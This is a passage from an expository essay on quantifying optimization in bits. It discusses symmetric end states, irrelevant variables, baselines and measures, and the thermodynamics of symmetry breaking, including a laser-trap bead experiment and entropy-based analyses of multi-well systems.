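Pooling equivalent end states greatly reduces the amount of optimization we attribute to training a neural network. A layer of 512 units has about 10^1166 equivalent orderings, or about 2^3,875. Suppose training finds a function so good that only one in a million random sets of weights does as well. With the orderings pooled, that is about 20 bits of optimization. If we count only the ordering that training happened to produce as the target, the figure rises to about 3,895 bits. More than 99 per cent of that reflects no achievement, since any other ordering would have given the same figure.

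### Where the extra bits come from

If the robot slides the rug into place without turning it, the rug keeps its starting orientation. The two extra bits that specify which of the four orientations it ends up in describe that starting orientation, and the robot did not contribute them. Similarly, the sign of the square-root program's answer depends entirely on the starting guess.

If the robot instead drops the rug and lets it spin, which way round it ends up depends on small bumps and draughts, so the two bits now describe that noise. The robot does not aim for a particular way round in either case.

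Repeated runs can show whether a system has done more than this. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a state, and for N equally likely states it is log₂ N bits. If the rug starts in a random arrangement, its entropy is 10 bits. If it always ends up in the right place but is equally likely to be in any of its four orientations, 2 bits remain, so the robot has removed 8. A robot that always puts the stain under the sofa removes all 10.

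But a system can remove uncertainty that nobody wanted it to remove. The groups of Llama 3.1 agents that chose between Q and M settled on M every time. This removed one more bit of uncertainty than settling on each letter half the time would have, although M was no better than Q. Entropy measures how much a system narrows its outcomes, but we need an evaluation to determine which part of that narrowing is useful.

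### Adding irrelevant variables

A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that one can make almost any system look like a powerful optimizer by describing it with more variables. For example, someone could add ten dummy variables to the square-root program and have it set them all to zero at every step. Each variable can start at any of 2^64 values but always ends at zero, so each adds 64 bits. The program then seems to show 640 more bits of optimization, though it is no better at finding square roots.

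Counting over the quotient does not solve this problem, because the quotient merges redundant copies of a target but does not remove a variable just because it is irrelevant. Any reshuffling of a dummy variable's non-zero values is a symmetry of the dynamics, since they all go to zero, so the quotient merges them. But no symmetry can exchange zero with one of the other values, because the dynamics leave zero unchanged and change the others. If we weight each orbit by the number of states in it, zero is still one value out of 18 billion billion, so reaching it still counts as 64 bits of optimization.

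An evaluation of how good each state is can remove the objection. If the dummy variables don't affect that evaluation, Yudkowsky's rule counts a correct square root as equally good whatever their values, so they add nothing to the measured optimization. Flint's definition is more vulnerable to the objection because it describes where a system goes without specifying which differences matter.

Ignoring such variables would also be wrong in some cases. For a program that wipes stored passwords, setting variables to zero is the entire task, and 64 bits per variable is a sensible measure of how much it erases.

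The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate set of variables. They hoped that different observers could then agree to within a constant, but suspected that this might be impossible. Another answer is to count only the possibilities that a particular observer takes seriously. This removes any reason to include dummy variables, but the number of bits then depends partly on the observer.

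The commenter also noticed that erasing a large variable is no harder than erasing a small one. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a similar point with two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first result counts for far more bits. The bits measure how rare a result is, which can be very different from how hard it was to get.

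### Choosing a baseline

So far we have assumed that every state is equally likely. If they are not, we can replace the share of states with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the robot stays switched off. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses this version, which also works when there are infinitely many states. The difficulty is deciding what would happen by default. As one commenter points out, a taco is less surprising to find in Berkeley than in a desert, and working out how much less surprising may be most of the problem.

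Suppose a run of the square-root program stops at the edge of its tolerance, about six ten-billionths from a root. With both roots in the target set, this result counts as 40.6 bits of optimization if every number the variable can store is equally likely, and 32.9 bits if the baseline is a number drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The figures differ because the numbers a computer can store are much denser near zero. Accepting only the positive root adds exactly one bit in both cases, because under either baseline a number and its negative are equally likely.

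When the baseline favors one end state, pooling the end states lowers the measured optimization by an amount that depends on which one the system reached. Suppose a ball dropped at random ends up in the left hollow three times in four. Counting only the left hollow as the goal then adds 0.4 bits, while counting only the right one adds 2.

### Measuring orbits

A baseline must also weight each orbit, because orbits can differ in size. In the corridor of five squares with a charger at each end, reaching a charger counts as 1.3 bits of optimization, because two of the five squares have chargers. Folding the corridor in half leaves three orbits, one for each distance from the middle. Counting these equally gives 1.6 bits, which is too high because the middle square, an orbit by itself, gets the same weight as the two end squares together. Weighting each orbit by its number of squares gives the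 correct 1.3 bits.

With a continuous symmetry we can't count the states in an orbit, so we need a measure, a rule that assigns a size or probability to each region. A comment on *Draft introduction to optimization* explains why a measure is enough when the states have a simple ordering. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has zero probability of equalling any particular value but a nonzero probability of ranking at least as high, so the number of bits of optimization is finite.

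For the Mexican hat, we have to allow some error, because its circle of lowest points has no area. A randomly placed ball has no chance of landing exactly on the circle, so reaching it exactly would count as infinitely many bits of optimization. Suppose the ball could start anywhere within 10 units of the centre, and that it counts as reaching the circle if it ends between 0.99 and 1.01 units from the centre.

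| Target | Bits |
|---|---|
| The whole ring | 11.3 |
| A stretch of 10 degrees | 16.5 |
| A stretch of 1 degree | 19.8 |
| A stretch of a thousandth of a degree | 29.7 |

Specifying which of the two square roots was reached adds one bit. There is no fixed number for a point on the ring, because the more precisely we specify the point, the more bits we seem to gain, without limit.

Even the figure for the whole ring depends on the measure, which here is area. If we instead consider only the distance from the centre and treat all distances up to 10 as equally likely, reaching the ring counts as 9.0 bits of optimization. This measure gives small circles too much weight, since a large circle has a longer circumference.

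Some orbits are infinitely long. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit works with any positive factor, and no probability distribution spreads evenly over all positive numbers. A specific baseline, such as the distribution of random starting weights, avoids this problem by making extreme factors unlikely.

### Does a target have to be small?

One objection to Flint's requirement of a small target set is that "small" needs a measure of size, and the most natural one is probability. If a system reliably reaches its target set, that set has a high probability, so it is large by this measure.

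To measure optimization, we could use the probability that the target would have had without the optimizer. This works for the rug, because we can ask where it would lie if the robot did nothing. It is harder to apply to Flint's definition, which doesn't single out an optimizer, so for a ball in a valley it isn't clear what we should remove.

Another commenter on Flint's essay saw no reason to limit the size of the target. The universe tends towards high-entropy states, which make up most of its possible states. Flint concluded that this is at best weak optimization. The commenter replied that a system that gets nearly everything in its basin into the target is a strong optimizer.

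Measuring optimization in bits makes a strict limit on target size unnecessary. Reaching a target that covers half the possible states shows one bit of optimization, and reaching one that covers 99 per cent shows about 0.01 bits. In the comments, Flint similarly suggested comparing the sizes of the target and the basin, so that the degree of optimization is zero when they are equal. Pooling more end states into one target always lowers the figure. Pooling all of them brings it to zero, so the gambler who always goes home richer, poorer or even has a target of a kind, but reaching it shows no optimization.

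This doesn't fully answer the commenter, who was interested in how reliably a system reaches its target. A system that always reaches a large target is good at something different from one that occasionally reaches a tiny target, but the bits for a single result measure only how small the target was.

### The physics of a symmetric choice

The bits also have a physical meaning. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, so by the second law of thermodynamics, at least one bit of entropy must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. This is a good exchange because we care about the switch's position and not the photon's state.

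Differences between equivalent end states can also hold unwanted entropy. Suppose a memory has 1,024 equally likely states with the same energy. By Landauer's principle, removing one bit of uncertainty takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Forcing the memory into one particular state removes ten bits of uncertainty, so it takes at least ten times this much work. If the memory can end up in any of four states, each equally often, this removes eight bits, and the minimum is eight times as much work as for one bit.

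Roldán, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Universal features in the energetics of symmetry breaking*, measured what happens when a system settles into one of several options. Suppose a particle moves freely among N equally likely regions until barriers rise between them and trap it in one. The number of states open to it has fallen by a factor of N, so its entropy has fallen by

k ln N,

which is log₂ N bits in physical units. If the options are not equally likely, the change for an option with probability p is k ln p, which is negative because p is less than 1.

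This fall needs no extra work, because the particle was already in one of the regions when the barriers rose. It does not break the second law, because someone who has not looked still doesn't know which region the particle is in, and on average this uncertainty exactly offsets the fall.

In the experiment, two laser traps held a plastic bead, a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water. When the traps were close together, the bead jumped between them. The researchers slowly moved one trap away until the bead stayed in whichever trap it was in, then brought the trap back. They repeated this cycle at least 200 times for each setting. By applying a voltage across the water, they could make the bead more likely to end up in whichever trap they chose.

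They used the bead's movements to calculate the heat it exchanged with the water, and from that the entropy change. The result followed k ln p closely over most of the range. It departed from the prediction only for very unlikely options, possibly because the bead took those too rarely to give good statistics.

Merging the traps again undoes the bead's confinement to one of them. The energy this takes depends on how likely the bead would be to end up in the same trap if the merging were run backwards. If both traps would be equally likely, merging them takes at least as much energy as the separation gained. Someone who knows which trap holds the bead can use less. Roldán and colleagues checked which trap held the bead and changed the voltage to favour that trap before merging the two. If run backwards, this merging would have put the bead in the same trap 93 or 99 per cent of the time, so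 it took very little energy.

This experiment is a version of the Szilard engine, a thought experiment in which information about a particle lets someone extract energy from heat. With the experiment's probabilities, the engine could extract at most about 0.62 kT per cycle, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect engine with two equally likely options. The measured entropy change over the cycle was negative, as such an engine requires, although the researchers did not do the final step, returning the voltage to its starting value. If they had ignored the bead's position and used the same voltage every time, they could not have gained energy on average.

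The two traps were equally good places for the bead to be, and nobody had aimed for either. But knowing which trap held the bead made it possible to extract a little energy, so the bits that distinguish equivalent end states can be useful to someone who reads them even when they show no optimization.

### Entropy as a sign of broken symmetry

To study symmetry breaking more generally, Sinha and Kooloth divide the entropy of a noisy system with several wells into two parts. One is the uncertainty about where in its well the system is, and the other is the information that its position gives about which well it is in. For N equally likely wells that do not overlap, the second part is log N, where N is the size of the orbit, not of the symmetry group. A square has eight symmetries, but in their example with four wells arranged in a square, the second part is log 4, or 2 bits. In their simulation,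 total entropy rose by about 2.1 bits when one well became four, and they attribute the excess over 2 bits to limited sampling and to wells that were not perfect copies.

The rise in entropy here describes the spread of a system's possible positions when we do not know which well it is in, whereas the earlier fall described one bead after it had settled in a trap.

If the wells overlap, the position gives less information. For example, if a reading identifies the correct well out of two only nine times in ten, it carries about half a bit instead of a whole one. As the noise gets weaker, the wells become easier to tell apart and the information approaches one bit.

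Total entropy can also fall when a symmetry breaks. If one well splits into four, each an eighth as wide as the original, the choice of well adds 2 bits but the narrower wells remove 3. The earlier paper *On Entropic Characterization of Symmetry Breaking in Dynamical Systems I* (Sinha and Kooloth, 2025) gives a formula that subtracts the log N term instead of adding it. Only the later formula follows from the definition of entropy, and it also fits the simulation with four wells.

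Rising entropy can be a sign that a symmetry is about to break. As a symmetric resting state becomes less stable, the system returns to it more slowly after each random kick, so its position spreads out. In the simplest case, halving the rate of return doubles the variance of the position and adds half a bit of entropy. An observer could therefore detect that one well is about to become two while the system is still in the middle, but the symmetry doesn't indicate which one the system will end up in.
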